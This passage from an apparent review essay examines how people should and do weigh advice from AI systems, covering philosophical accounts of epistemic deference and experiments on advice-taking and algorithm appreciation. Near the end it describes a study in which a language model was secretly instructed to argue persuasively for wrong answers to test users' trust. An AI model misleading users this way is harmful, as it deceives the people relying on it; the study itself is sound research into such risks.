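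Preemption also makes it hard to explain how anyone could reject an absurd verdict. Zagzebski imagines a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and she agrees that the patient may stop treating this physician as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can recognize the prescription as absurd only by using prior knowledge about pills, which preemption sets aside.

Jäger also discusses the objection that authorities don't know everything. He retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and left without explaining why. The instructor knew the flight by heart, but Bocheński couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind the plan.

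Dormandy (2017), in a paper also titled *Epistemic Authority*, argues that a person who has good reasons for a belief but doesn't use them loses some of the justification for it. In a probabilistic version of this argument that Jäger reports, an authority's belief and one's own reason together support a claim better than the authority's belief alone, provided that the two are consistent and logically independent and don't make each other less likely.

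Those conditions are too weak. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong only when the manager is wrong too. Her evidence and the AI's answer meet all three conditions, yet her agreement lowers the chance that the AI is right from 90% to 88%. Her reasons strengthen the case only if they contain information that the AI's answer doesn't already reflect.

### The preemptionist reply

Preemptionists have since built this point into their view. Constantin and Grundmann, in another paper called *Epistemic Authority*, argue that an authority's belief gives a layperson both a reason to adopt the belief and a reason to think that the authority has already evaluated the layperson's own evidence, and done it better. The second reason is an undercutting defeater, which means it removes the support that evidence seemed to give without supporting the opposite conclusion. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*,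 gives the example of a man who sees widgets that look red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red no longer counts as evidence, however vivid the color.

By the same reasoning, if the AI has the October figures and handles them better than the manager does, a slow October gives her no further reason to lower its forecast.

Grundmann limits preemption to cases that meet three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that:

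- she has relevant evidence that the expert lacks;
- the expert's verdict rests on considerations from outside the expert's field;
- the same evidence would allow several equally rational answers.

He thinks that these conditions usually hold between a layperson and a human expert. The first condition is less safe to assume with AI. A forecasting system with a fixed list of inputs did not use a phone call, and the manager can confirm this by checking the list. A general chatbot may have learned from a vast amount of text about retail, but it has no information about her customers unless somebody supplies it.

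Jäger criticizes how preemptionists handle a layperson's own evidence. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann reply that eyesight settles this question as well as astronomy does, so the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose authority over the question even if the layperson looked up and saw the comet.

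Grundmann also accepts that laypeople can't reject a verdict merely because it seems absurd, since some true claims seem absurd. If somebody adds 12 meters to a rope that fits tightly around the equator, it will hang 1.9 meters above the ground all the way around. A layperson who rejected this as absurd would be wrong. Grundmann allows laypeople to reject an expert's verdict only for reasons from outside the field, such as disagreement among experts or a mistake in logic.

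### Lange's account of deference to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends this debate to AI systems. He defines AI preemptionism as the view that the output of a recognized "artificial epistemic authority" should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. An artificial epistemic authority is an AI system in a much better position than the user to answer questions in some domain. Philosophers disagree about whether AI can have this status. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison with human experts against a recent critic and argue that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert. The track-record argument doesn't require AI to have this status, because its premises concern only how often a source is right.

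Lange argues that three standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI. The first is that people may defer uncritically. Users who see a system's impressive record may assume that it has already considered their reasons, and drop good ones. Lange predicts this behavior but gives no measurements of it, and a record that lists the system's misses should make the mistake less likely. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) describes a related danger, misinformed deference, in which users pay careful attention to misleading signs of reliability.

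The second objection is that preemption can trap people in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it can shape what people see, and because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might alert them. The last point is out of date for chatbots, which now often express doubt and write out their reasoning. Users still have to find out whether those signs are reliable.

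The third objection is that preemption requires people to give up their own reasons and may leave them with none. A doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis in place of her own reasoning no longer understands why she believes it, though her patients may still be better off if such diagnoses are right more often than hers. Whether reliability can make up for a lack of explanation is a separate debate.

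Lange prefers a total evidence view, in which the AI's output contributes to the user's reasons instead of replacing them. His rule tells users to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations, and Grundmann's version of preemption has a counterpart to each:

| Lange's condition | Example | Grundmann's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Domain mismatch | The system has a record on heaters but is now forecasting garden chairs | The verdict falls outside the expert's domain |
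| Signs of unreliability | Its forecasts have been too high for five months | Independent signs that the source is misinformed or dishonest |
| A conflicting authority | An equally reliable system forecasts 90 heaters, not 140 | Other experts disagree |
| Evidence the AI probably did not consider | A hotel phoned this morning to order 15 heaters | The layperson has evidence that the expert lacks |

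Under Lange's rule, the user defers if none of the four applies. A manager who follows this rule will therefore nearly always place the same order as one who follows Grundmann's. Both adopt the AI's forecast in ordinary months, and both use what they know about the hotel.

Lange's definition and his rule don't fit together perfectly. The definition implies that the manager's reasons should contribute to her conclusion even in an ordinary month, but the rule tells her to defer. If deferring means adopting the AI's forecast, her reasons have no effect on the order. If it means giving the forecast a very high weight, her order will differ slightly from the one the forecast implies, and when the AI has already used her evidence, that difference comes from counting the evidence twice.

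The views differ more clearly when a verdict is absurd, such as a forecast of 1,400 heaters. Lackey would let the manager reject the forecast as highly doubtful. Grundmann would let her reject it only if she had a reason from outside the field. Lange's four conditions don't cover the case either, because one strange forecast is not a recurring error. Lackey's policy is better here. If the joint record shows that the two forecasts usually differ by about 11 heaters, a difference of 1,300 suggests that something has gone wrong, such as a misplaced decimal point. The manager can draw that conclusion without trusting her own forecast over the AI's. An unusually large disagreement should therefore be a fifth reason to withhold deference.

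*The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* argues that some qualified versions of preemption can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. The same question arises for Lange's rule whenever none of its four conditions applies.

The choice between replacing one's reasons and weighing them matters more when the user's own thinking is part of the goal. In *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, Lange (2026) argues that patients who let a chatbot's verdicts replace their own reasons would weaken the self-knowledge and critical reflection that therapy is meant to develop. He leaves open whether patients can keep their deference in proportion over months of conversation, since users tend to treat such systems as people. The shop manager has a similar but smaller problem. If she stops talking to customers because the AI's forecasts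 are better, she won't hear about the next hotel order and will have little to fall back on if the system fails.

### Experts, gurus and letting a source decide

Formal work on deference replaces "reasons" with probabilities. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes two ways to defer completely. To treat an adviser as an expert is to adopt the adviser's probability as one's own. If the weather forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, so do you. Let P be your probabilities, P′ the adviser's, and H any claim in the adviser's field. Then

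P(H, given that the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H)

This is reasonable only if the adviser has all your information and handles it properly. Elga imagines that you have secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain. The forecaster doesn't know this and gives rain a 5% chance. You shouldn't adopt the 5%, but you can still rely on the forecaster's judgment by asking what probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru. If X is your extra information,

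P(H, given that the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H, given X)

This distinction settles much of the dispute over preemption. A manager who treats the AI as a guru keeps her private information but lets the AI weigh it. She may have to guess what a human adviser would conclude from that information, whereas she can often enter the hotel's order into an AI system and rerun the forecast. However, a record of forecasts made without such information is weaker evidence of how well the system uses it.

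Elga thinks that complete deference of either kind is rarely justified. If the forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. Matching also causes a problem when there are two advisers. Gallow shows in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that no consistent set of probabilities lets a person match each of two weather forecasters when hearing either one alone and also take a weighted average when their forecasts differ. In the earlier ten-month table, for example, both judges were perfectly calibrated, but when one gave 80% and the other 40%, the answer was always no.

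*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that a person can reasonably defer to an expert without adopting the expert's probabilities. Suppose one of two possibilities must be true, and you think they are equally likely. You know that an expert will give the first a 90% chance if it is true, and the second an 80% chance if it is true instead. If the expert gives the first a 90% chance, you should be certain of it, because the expert would otherwise have given it only 20%. You would still let the expert decide for you, because the expert always leans toward the truth.

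Under a principle called Value, you defer to a source if, for every decision, you expect to do at least as well by letting its probabilities decide as by using your own. This is provably equivalent to a condition called Total Trust, which requires that when you learn the source's estimate of any quantity is at least some number, your own estimate should be at least that number too. Under an older principle, you adopt the opinions the source would have if it learned that it was the expert. That principle is too permissive because it can count you as deferring to a source that always leans toward the wrong answer, which Value rules out.

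People usually defer on particular questions, and there Value can hold even if the source is somewhat miscalibrated. Suppose the AI has given these probabilities that monthly sales would exceed 100 heaters, and that the same frequencies will continue:

| AI's probability | Months | Months in which sales exceeded 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 10 | 6 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 |

An extra delivery earns the shop $350 if sales exceed 100 and loses $650 if they don't, so it is worth ordering only if the chance of sales exceeding 100 is above 65%. Without the AI, the manager knows only that sales exceed 100 in 60% of months, so she never orders the delivery and earns nothing extra. If she follows the AI's probabilities, she orders it in 20 months and earns $3,000 in total. She shouldn't adopt the AI's 70% as her own probability, because the true frequency is 60%, but she should still prefer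 its decisions to her own without it. The same is true of any other decision that depends only on whether sales exceed 100.

She can do better than either by using the record. If she treats the AI's "70%" as 60%, she orders the delivery only in the ten months when it gives 90%, and earns $3,500.

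## How much weight do people give to advice from humans and machines?

The mean weight of 0.39 in judge-advisor experiments comes from 346 measurements in 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants in total. The pooled data provide no evidence that adults' use of advice varies with age, gender or culture. The experimenter's description of the adviser matters most. People give advice a weight of 0.48 when the description suggests a high-quality adviser, such as an expert or the average of many earlier participants. The weight is 0.37 when the description is neutral, such as "another participant", and 0.32 when it suggests a weak adviser, such as a novice.

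By the best-weight formula, if errors are independent, a weight of 0.37 is right when the adviser's average squared error is 1.7 times one's own. For a weight of 0.32 the factor is 2.1, and for 0.48 it is 1.1. People therefore act as if a stranger from their own group were clearly less accurate than they are, and as if an expert were about as accurate. An expert whose typical error is half of theirs would deserve a weight of 0.8.

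Psychologists call this egocentric discounting: giving one's own estimate more weight than its accuracy justifies. Some participants are more accurate than their advisers and may be right to give the advice a weight of 0.37. But when participants and advisers come from the same group, they are equally accurate on average, so the participants can't all be more accurate than their advisers.

The true weights may be lower than these averages, because studies in which people made little use of advice may have gone unpublished. A statistical correction for missing studies gives a weight of about 0.41 for high-quality advisers, although a second test showed no clear sign of missing studies in that group. Also, when people move away from the advice, researchers usually record a weight of zero rather than a negative one, which raises the average slightly.

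The average is a poor guide to any particular situation, because results vary so much that the mean weight under a new set of conditions could plausibly fall anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The type of question explains some of this variation. When people know nothing about the adviser's quality, they move 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on forecasts and matters of opinion. A manager forecasting sales may therefore discount advice less than the typical participant does.

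### Ignoring, averaging and adopting

Because individual weights cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, groups with the same mean weight can gain very different amounts from advice. Suppose that judges and advisers each have a typical error of 10 and that their errors are independent. The three groups below all have a mean weight of 0.39:

| What the judges do | Typical error of final estimates |
|---|---|
| Everyone moves 39% of the way | 7.2 |
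| 40% keep their estimate, 42% go halfway, 18% adopt the advice | 8.9 |
| 61% keep their estimate, 39% adopt the advice | 10.0 |

If everyone moved exactly halfway toward the advice, the typical error would be 7.1. The first group comes so close to this that discounting the advice adds almost nothing to its error. The last group gains nothing from the advice, because replacing one estimate with another of equal quality doesn't cancel any errors.

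The table assumes that people choose between the two estimates without knowing which is better this time. If they can tell, choosing may beat averaging. For example, a manager might keep her own forecast only in months when she knows about a large order. Her weights would be the same mixture of zeros and ones as those of someone choosing at random, but her results would be much better.

In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analyzed more than 100,000 judgments from 49 judge-advisor studies and classified each response as declining the advice, adopting it or compromising. Overall, people compromised most often and fully adopted the advice relatively rarely. But the studies and participants differed widely, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

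These differences suggest two remedies for underused advice. People who adjust too cautiously toward advice need to learn how much weight to give it, but those who usually decline it first need a reason to consider it, because they may never use a more precise estimate of the adviser's accuracy.

### Why people discount advice

One explanation for why people discount advice is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. If this were the whole cause, discounting would be partly sensible, because an estimate is easier to trust when the reasons for it are known.

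Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. They asked 99 Americans to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. The participants then saw each of their answers again next to somebody else's and could revise it. On the sixth question, the experimenters labeled the participant's own answer as the other person's, and labeled a number the participant had never given as the participant's own. For example, someone who had answered 65 saw "76" as their earlier answer and "65" as the advice.

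When the experimenters later described the trick, 23% of the participants said they had noticed it. The others favored the number presented as their own over the one they had actually thought of, which was presented as advice. If they had been relying on their original reasons, they should have favored the "advice". They might have invented reasons for the false answer on the spot, but time pressure did not reduce the discounting in another of the four experiments, which makes that less likely. Trouche and colleagues also cite work by Soll and Mannes, who found that people discounted advice just as much after the information behind their first estimates was removed.

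Another possible explanation for discounting is anchoring, in which people adjust too little from their first estimate. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* raises two objections. People also discount advice that they receive before they see the task, when they have no first estimate to anchor on. And anchoring should produce many small adjustments, but people often don't adjust at all and sometimes adopt the advice completely. Trouche and colleagues add that anchoring effects usually fade quickly, while discounting persists even when people do several other tasks between making their first estimate and receiving the advice.

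Still, already having an opinion does seem to affect how people use advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that people used several advisers' opinions with little bias when they had been unable to form their own beforehand. This result is consistent with anchoring, but it fits any other explanation based on attachment to one's own answer equally well.

Overconfidence explains part of the effect. Soll and Mannes found that people consistently overrated their own ability relative to their advisers'. But people still gave their own estimates too much weight even after the analysis controlled for this.

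Two experiments with artificial advisers support the same conclusion more directly. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) showed 89 people a cloud of moving dots for half a second and asked which way most of the dots were heading. The participants then saw an adviser's answer before giving their own final answer. Each participant worked with seven advisers, including one that was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and one that was 20 points less accurate. For every trial, the researchers calculated the best answer a participant could have given with the information available.

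People did rely more on the better advisers, and their final answers generally improved. But they gave their own judgment too much weight, and they fell furthest short of the best possible answers when the adviser was good. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants their own accuracy and the adviser's, and the errors persisted. Not knowing the track records therefore can't be the main cause, and neither can overrating one's own record, unless people disbelieved the figures. Zonca and colleagues also found that participants did not consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to each new trial.

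The remaining explanation is that discounting advice is sensible caution. Trouche and colleagues argue that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them because other people's interests rarely match their own. On this account, which they call vigilant conservatism, people favor their existing beliefs by default but give advice more weight when the adviser appears competent and honest or offers a strong argument.

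Other experiments show that expertise and arguments raise the weight people give to advice. That is weak evidence for this theory, since nearly any theory of advice would predict it. The theory also concerns what discounting is for, so it is compatible with almost any psychological mechanism. It less easily explains why participants discounted advice from Zonca and colleagues' artificial advisers, which had no interests of their own and whose accuracy the participants knew. A general habit of caution might carry over to such cases, where it only makes people less accurate.

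No single explanation fits all this evidence, and *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* notes that several mechanisms could operate together. For someone who has a track record to use, the most useful finding is that people still moved too little toward the advice when they knew both records. If the manager looks at the AI's record and then judges by feel how far to move, she will probably move too little as well.

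### Advice from machines

For decades, researchers who studied judgment assumed that people distrust algorithms. Clinicians had reacted with disbelief when Paul Meehl told them that simple formulas could predict better than they did. Later experiments showed that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, a reaction researchers named algorithm aversion.

In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore studied how people treat an algorithm before they have seen how it performs. They gave everyone in an experiment the same numerical advice and changed only its label. In the first three experiments, the advice was the average of many earlier participants' estimates, so they could truthfully attribute it either to people or to a simple algorithm.

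| What participants estimated | Weight on advice from people | Weight on the same advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's place in the coming week's charts | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much a stranger would like a possible date | 0.26 | 0.38 |

People gave more weight to the algorithm in all three experiments, a pattern Logg and colleagues named algorithm appreciation. Logg and colleagues also showed the materials for the dating experiment to 119 other researchers, who predicted on average that people would give 0.14 more weight to human advice than to the algorithm's.

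The preference weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. In another experiment, people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus before they had made one themselves. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. This difference explains some of the conflict between the two literatures. Someone who rejects an algorithm in favor of their own answer may not distrust algorithms, since they would probably reject another person's advice even more readily.

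Professional experience also reduced the effect. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government. The professionals gave little weight to advice of either kind, which made their forecasts less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. However, this comparison rests on only three forecasts, and on one of them the advice was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyberattack, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline. Radiologists also give AI predictions too little weight.

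People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that the human advice came from one randomly chosen earlier participant and that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314. The right weights were therefore about 0.5 for the person and nearly 1 for the algorithm. People gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they underweighted the person by about 0.26 and the algorithm by about 0.66.

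*Leaving money on the table* reports the same pattern in a different task, in which 127 people tried to detect a signal with or without a diagnostic aid. Their use of the aid was always worse than optimal, but it fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People respond to an adviser's quality, but much less than they should. As AI advisers improve, people may therefore lose more accuracy by underusing them, even if they give them more weight.

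Whether people favor machines depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people favor AI over humans when they think the AI is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for the decision to account for a person's individual circumstances. When both conditions held, people favored AI by 0.27 standard deviations; otherwise, they favored humans by 0.50.

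These effects are moderate. Assuming responses are normally distributed, a random person judging the AI would respond more favorably than a random person judging the human about 58% of the time when both conditions hold, and 36% of the time when they don't. Forecasting heater sales meets both conditions for most people. Advice about whether to leave a marriage would probably not meet the second condition, even if the AI gave good advice.

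The two conditions don't fit every case. Predicting whether one particular stranger would enjoy a date with another seems to call for attention to the individual, but Logg and colleagues' participants gave the algorithm more weight. One possible reason is that the combined results include both attitudes and behavior toward AI, and the preference for AI was stronger in attitudes. What people say about a source of advice may differ from how they use its advice to revise an estimate. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports that people tend to prefer advice that combines human and algorithmic input when they choose a source, but that such preferences often differ from the weight they give to advice when they haven't chosen the source.

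Other evidence suggests that labeling advice as human or AI may make little difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reanalyzed four tasks in which another team had given laypeople identical advice, labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. People revised their beliefs in much the same way under both labels. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviewed economics experiments from 2020 to 2026 and found neither a general aversion to AI nor a general preference for it.

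In most of these studies, people have one adviser at a time, but an employee may now get one recommendation from the company's system and another from a personal AI assistant. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, studied this situation with 69 people who made forecasts as the manager of a city. When participants saw recommendations from two AI sources, they kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first judgment, as they would if they counted all three numbers equally. That gives the second AI too much influence if the two systems share most of their errors, as language models often do.

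### What stating an adviser's accuracy does

*The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from human experts, algorithms and "human-in-the-loop" systems, in which a person works with an algorithm's output. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. Stating the accuracy increased the use of advice from all three sources, and participants used advice from more accurate sources more, whatever the type of source.

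Kovach and colleagues found that telling people how accurate an AI system was had almost no effect on how they used its advice. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw the AI's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could change their answer. The researchers told half of them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, better than most people but worse than the best. With each verdict, this half also saw how often the AI was right for people over and under 21. The other half received no information about its accuracy. Across 60,252 pairs of first and final estimates, the two groups revised their answers in much the same way.

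Both groups gained less than they could have. Their first answers were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of cases and their final answers in 66.2%, while always adopting the AI's verdict would have been right in 76.3%. The average belief moved 7 percentage points toward the verdict, but people changed nothing in 78.6% of cases, so they moved by about 33 points on average in the rest. Thirty-two of the 377 participants never changed an answer.

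People revised their beliefs most when the AI contradicted something they had been nearly certain of. The table compares their average revisions with those the AI's error rates would justify. The last column assumes that the person's first belief is well calibrated and that the AI's errors are independent of the person's.

| First belief that the person is over 21 | AI's verdict | Final belief | Justified belief |
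|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% |
| 98% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

By this standard, people who were nearly certain moved too far, and people who were unsure moved far too little. The large moves may not have been mistakes. People often reported near certainty, yet their first answers were right less than two-thirds of the time, so many were probably overconfident, and a contradiction from the AI was a good reason for a large correction. The small moves near 50% are harder to defend, because someone who has almost no idea of a person's age has little evidence to weigh against an adviser that is right three times in four.

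When people were already nearly certain and the AI agreed with them, their belief moved by less than 1 point. They had almost no room to become more certain, so a weight close to zero here is weak evidence of whether they trust the AI.

Stating the accuracy mattered in Cillo and colleagues' experiment but not in Kovach and colleagues', most likely because Kovach and colleagues' participants learned little from the figure. In a survey at the end, those who had seen it estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, and those who had not estimated it at 67%. Kovach and colleagues suggest that stating accuracy may help more where people start out with a badly mistaken view of the AI. The experiments also made different comparisons. Cillo and colleagues examined whether people made more use of more accurate sources, whereas Kovach and colleagues compared one figure with no figure, and a number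 is easier to use when there is another to compare it with.

The form of the advice may also have contributed. An accuracy of 76% is a fairly clear reason to choose the AI's answer over a guess, but turning a verdict of "More likely Over 21" into a new probability takes a calculation that few people would do in their heads, let alone 160 times in 40 minutes.

Learning how accurate an AI is may not be enough to make people weight its advice correctly. The information raised participants' estimate of how often the AI's "Over 21" verdict was right from 65% to 71%, but their use of that verdict barely changed. In both studies, people who thought an adviser more accurate also relied on it more. However, a general liking for AI could raise both, in which case correcting someone's estimate of an AI's accuracy would not necessarily change their decisions. Zonca and colleagues' participants also had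 difficulty acting on what they knew.

A shop manager who sees "76% accurate" beside every forecast therefore can't be expected to give the forecasts the right weight. Kovach and colleagues suggest that people may need to know how informative the AI is in the case at hand, how much its evidence overlaps with their own, or which features produced its recommendation.

### Naive advice weighting

People can also give advice a reasonable weight on average and still use it badly in particular cases. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a habit they call naive advice weighting, in which a person averages their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

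Suppose the manager always gives the AI's forecast a weight of 0.8. In an ordinary month, she has no useful information beyond what the AI uses. In another month, she alone knows about the hotel's order for 15 heaters, so she adds 15 to her own forecast.

| | Ordinary month | Month with the hotel's order |
|---|---|---|
| Her own forecast | 100 | 115 |
| The AI's forecast | 140 | 140 |
| Her order at a constant weight of 0.8 | 132 | 135 |
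| Her order if only private information moves her from the AI's forecast | 140 | 155 |

In the ordinary month, her order differs from the AI's forecast by eight heaters for no good reason. In the other month, she has an excellent reason to order more than the AI suggests, but she orders less. Her order includes only three of the hotel's 15 heaters, because a weight of 0.8 on the AI leaves a weight of 0.2 for everything she knows.

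Changing the weight can't solve this. A higher weight on the AI's forecast would bring her closer to it in ordinary months, but she would account for less of the hotel's order. With a weight of 0, she would account for all of the order but ignore the AI's forecast. A person who weights naively therefore follows the algorithm too closely when their private information is valuable and not closely enough when it isn't.

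In the first of three online experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to weight the algorithm's advice naively, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The second experiment tested feature transparency, which means showing users what information the algorithm uses, but not necessarily how it uses it. This helped people judge when and how to depart from the algorithm's predictions, and their error fell by 25%. The manager would get the same help from checking whether the system's inputs include phone orders.

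In the third experiment, the researchers tried to stop people from averaging at all by encouraging them to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information, as in the last row of the table. This reduced error by 34%. With this approach, the manager estimates how many heaters to add or subtract for what they know that the AI doesn't, instead of deciding how far to trust the AI.

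That rule loses a little accuracy if her own forecast contains something useful that she can't put into words, as in the earlier example where its weight should be 0.2. She can avoid this loss by correcting the AI's forecast before averaging. Adding the hotel's order raises the AI's forecast to 155, and a weight of 0.8 on that and 0.2 on her own 115 gives an order of 147. This average includes the hotel's full order because both forecasts include it.

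A constant weight is only a tendency, so this finding is compatible with Helmer and colleagues' evidence that people switch between declining, compromising and adopting. A weight that varies can also be just as naive as a constant one. If the manager sometimes adopts the AI's forecast and sometimes ignores it because of her mood, or because her own forecast happens to be far from it, her weight changes without reflecting any more of what the hotel told her.

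## What do people learn from watching an adviser succeed and fail?

Most people who take advice from an AI never see a figure for its accuracy, but they sometimes find out whether its advice was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what people learn this way from assistants that argue for their answers in conversation. Across four experiments, an assistant's record changed how much people relied on it only when they were shown the correct answers.

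### Five conversations with an assistant

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. For example, they had to choose whether a billiard ball or an exact model of the Earth of the same size would be smoother. They got only about half of the questions right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The assistant was a language model with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer.

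Over the first four conversations, the assistant built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to the assistant's. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

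| Experiment | Saw correct answers? | Switched: adviser always right before | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations (106 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations (97 students) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser (123 adults) | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

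In the first two experiments, participants felt very unsure about the fifth question, so switching was easy. The third experiment instead used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. It also randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments had taken place at different times. With feedback, 67% of participants switched after the assistant gave four right answers, and 21% switched after it gave four wrong ones. Without feedback, slightly more switched when the assistant had always been wrong than when it had always been right, but chance could easily explain the difference.

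In the third experiment, everyone who switched moved from a right answer to a wrong one, so a good record made people less accurate on the last question. Switching was still reasonable, because participants with feedback had just learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong and that the assistant had been right all four times. The 21% who followed an assistant that had been wrong all four times are harder to defend, because on a two-choice question such a record is a reason to pick the opposite answer.

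Conversation made the assistants more persuasive. Another 217 students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message stating the assistant's answer. When students received feedback, 25% followed this message after four right answers from the assistant, and 6% did after four wrong ones. An assistant that was always wrong but could argue for its answers was almost as persuasive as one that was always right but gave only the one-line message.

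### Why trust started high and fell

In the fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI assistant switched to its answer in the first conversation. After it had given four right answers, 90% switched, which was not reliably higher. Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust the assistant until it proved itself, but they conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained.

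That conclusion may slightly understate what a good record adds. Most of the answers the AI defended in those first conversations were true, compared with half in the last, and true answers are easier to defend. A fairer comparison uses only first conversations in which the AI was equally likely to defend either side, and there four right answers raised switching from 74% to 90%. A bad record had a larger effect. In the first experiment, the share of disagreeing participants whom the never-right assistant persuaded fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth.

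Jones and colleagues suggest several reasons for the high starting point. The questions were factual, and people may defer to a fluent, detailed explanation of a physics problem more readily than to one about politics. The instructions called the assistant an "advisor", not a debater, and nobody earned money for being right.

Without feedback, people noticed some of the assistant's errors. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. But resisting its false answers didn't make people more skeptical in the fifth conversation. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

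People also need some knowledge of a subject to notice errors. Across all four experiments, the AI's advantage when arguing for the truth was about 1 percentage point among people who had been 50% sure of their answer, and about 17 points among those who had been 90% sure. Since people often ask an AI about things they don't know, they won't be able to recognize many of its errors.

Even people who concluded that an assistant was unreliable often followed it. In the first experiment, participants rated the assistant that was never right an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% switched to its answer. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were of their own answers. Zonca and colleagues' participants likewise failed to apply what they knew about an adviser to each new decision.

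Participants were also poor at working out why the assistant was wrong. Somebody had instructed the never-right assistant to mislead them, but they thought it was about as likely to have made errors. The difference matters for future advice because an adviser that makes honest mistakes may be reliable on easier questions, while one that is trying to mislead can do so selectively.

People do respond to an adviser's intentions when someone tells them what those intentions might be. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* reports an experiment in which 17 people estimated the dates of events with help from two advisers. A program generated both advisers' advice in the same way, but the instructions warned that one adviser might sometimes try to mislead. Even when participants considered a particular piece of that adviser's advice honest, they gave it a weight of 0.48, compared with 0.67 for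 the other adviser's advice. The sample is very small, but an earlier run of the experiment produced the same results.

### Human advisers in the same role

In the fourth experiment, some of the 386 participants played the adviser and argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. The AI, now GPT-5, was more persuasive than these people overall, and only the AI clearly benefited from a good record. Its success rate in the final conversation was 35 percentage points higher after four right answers than after two. For human advisers the difference was 6 points, which could be due to chance.

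Perhaps people expect machines to behave consistently and so rely more on a machine's record to predict how it will perform. But the human advisers also often couldn't explain the answers they were defending. When they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One said that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. Someone who hears that and then learns the answer was right has little reason to think the adviser is knowledgeable. A human expert with the same record might have gained much more trust, so the experiment doesn't show that people generally learn less from human records.

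The four experiments leave several practical questions open. Each record consisted of four short conversations in one sitting, while people may use a real assistant hundreds of times over several years. The first three experiments used students at one American university. The fourth used a broader group of adults but had no condition without feedback. The assistants also argued for answers they had been assigned, whereas a real assistant's errors are usually unintended, and few real assistants are wrong every time.

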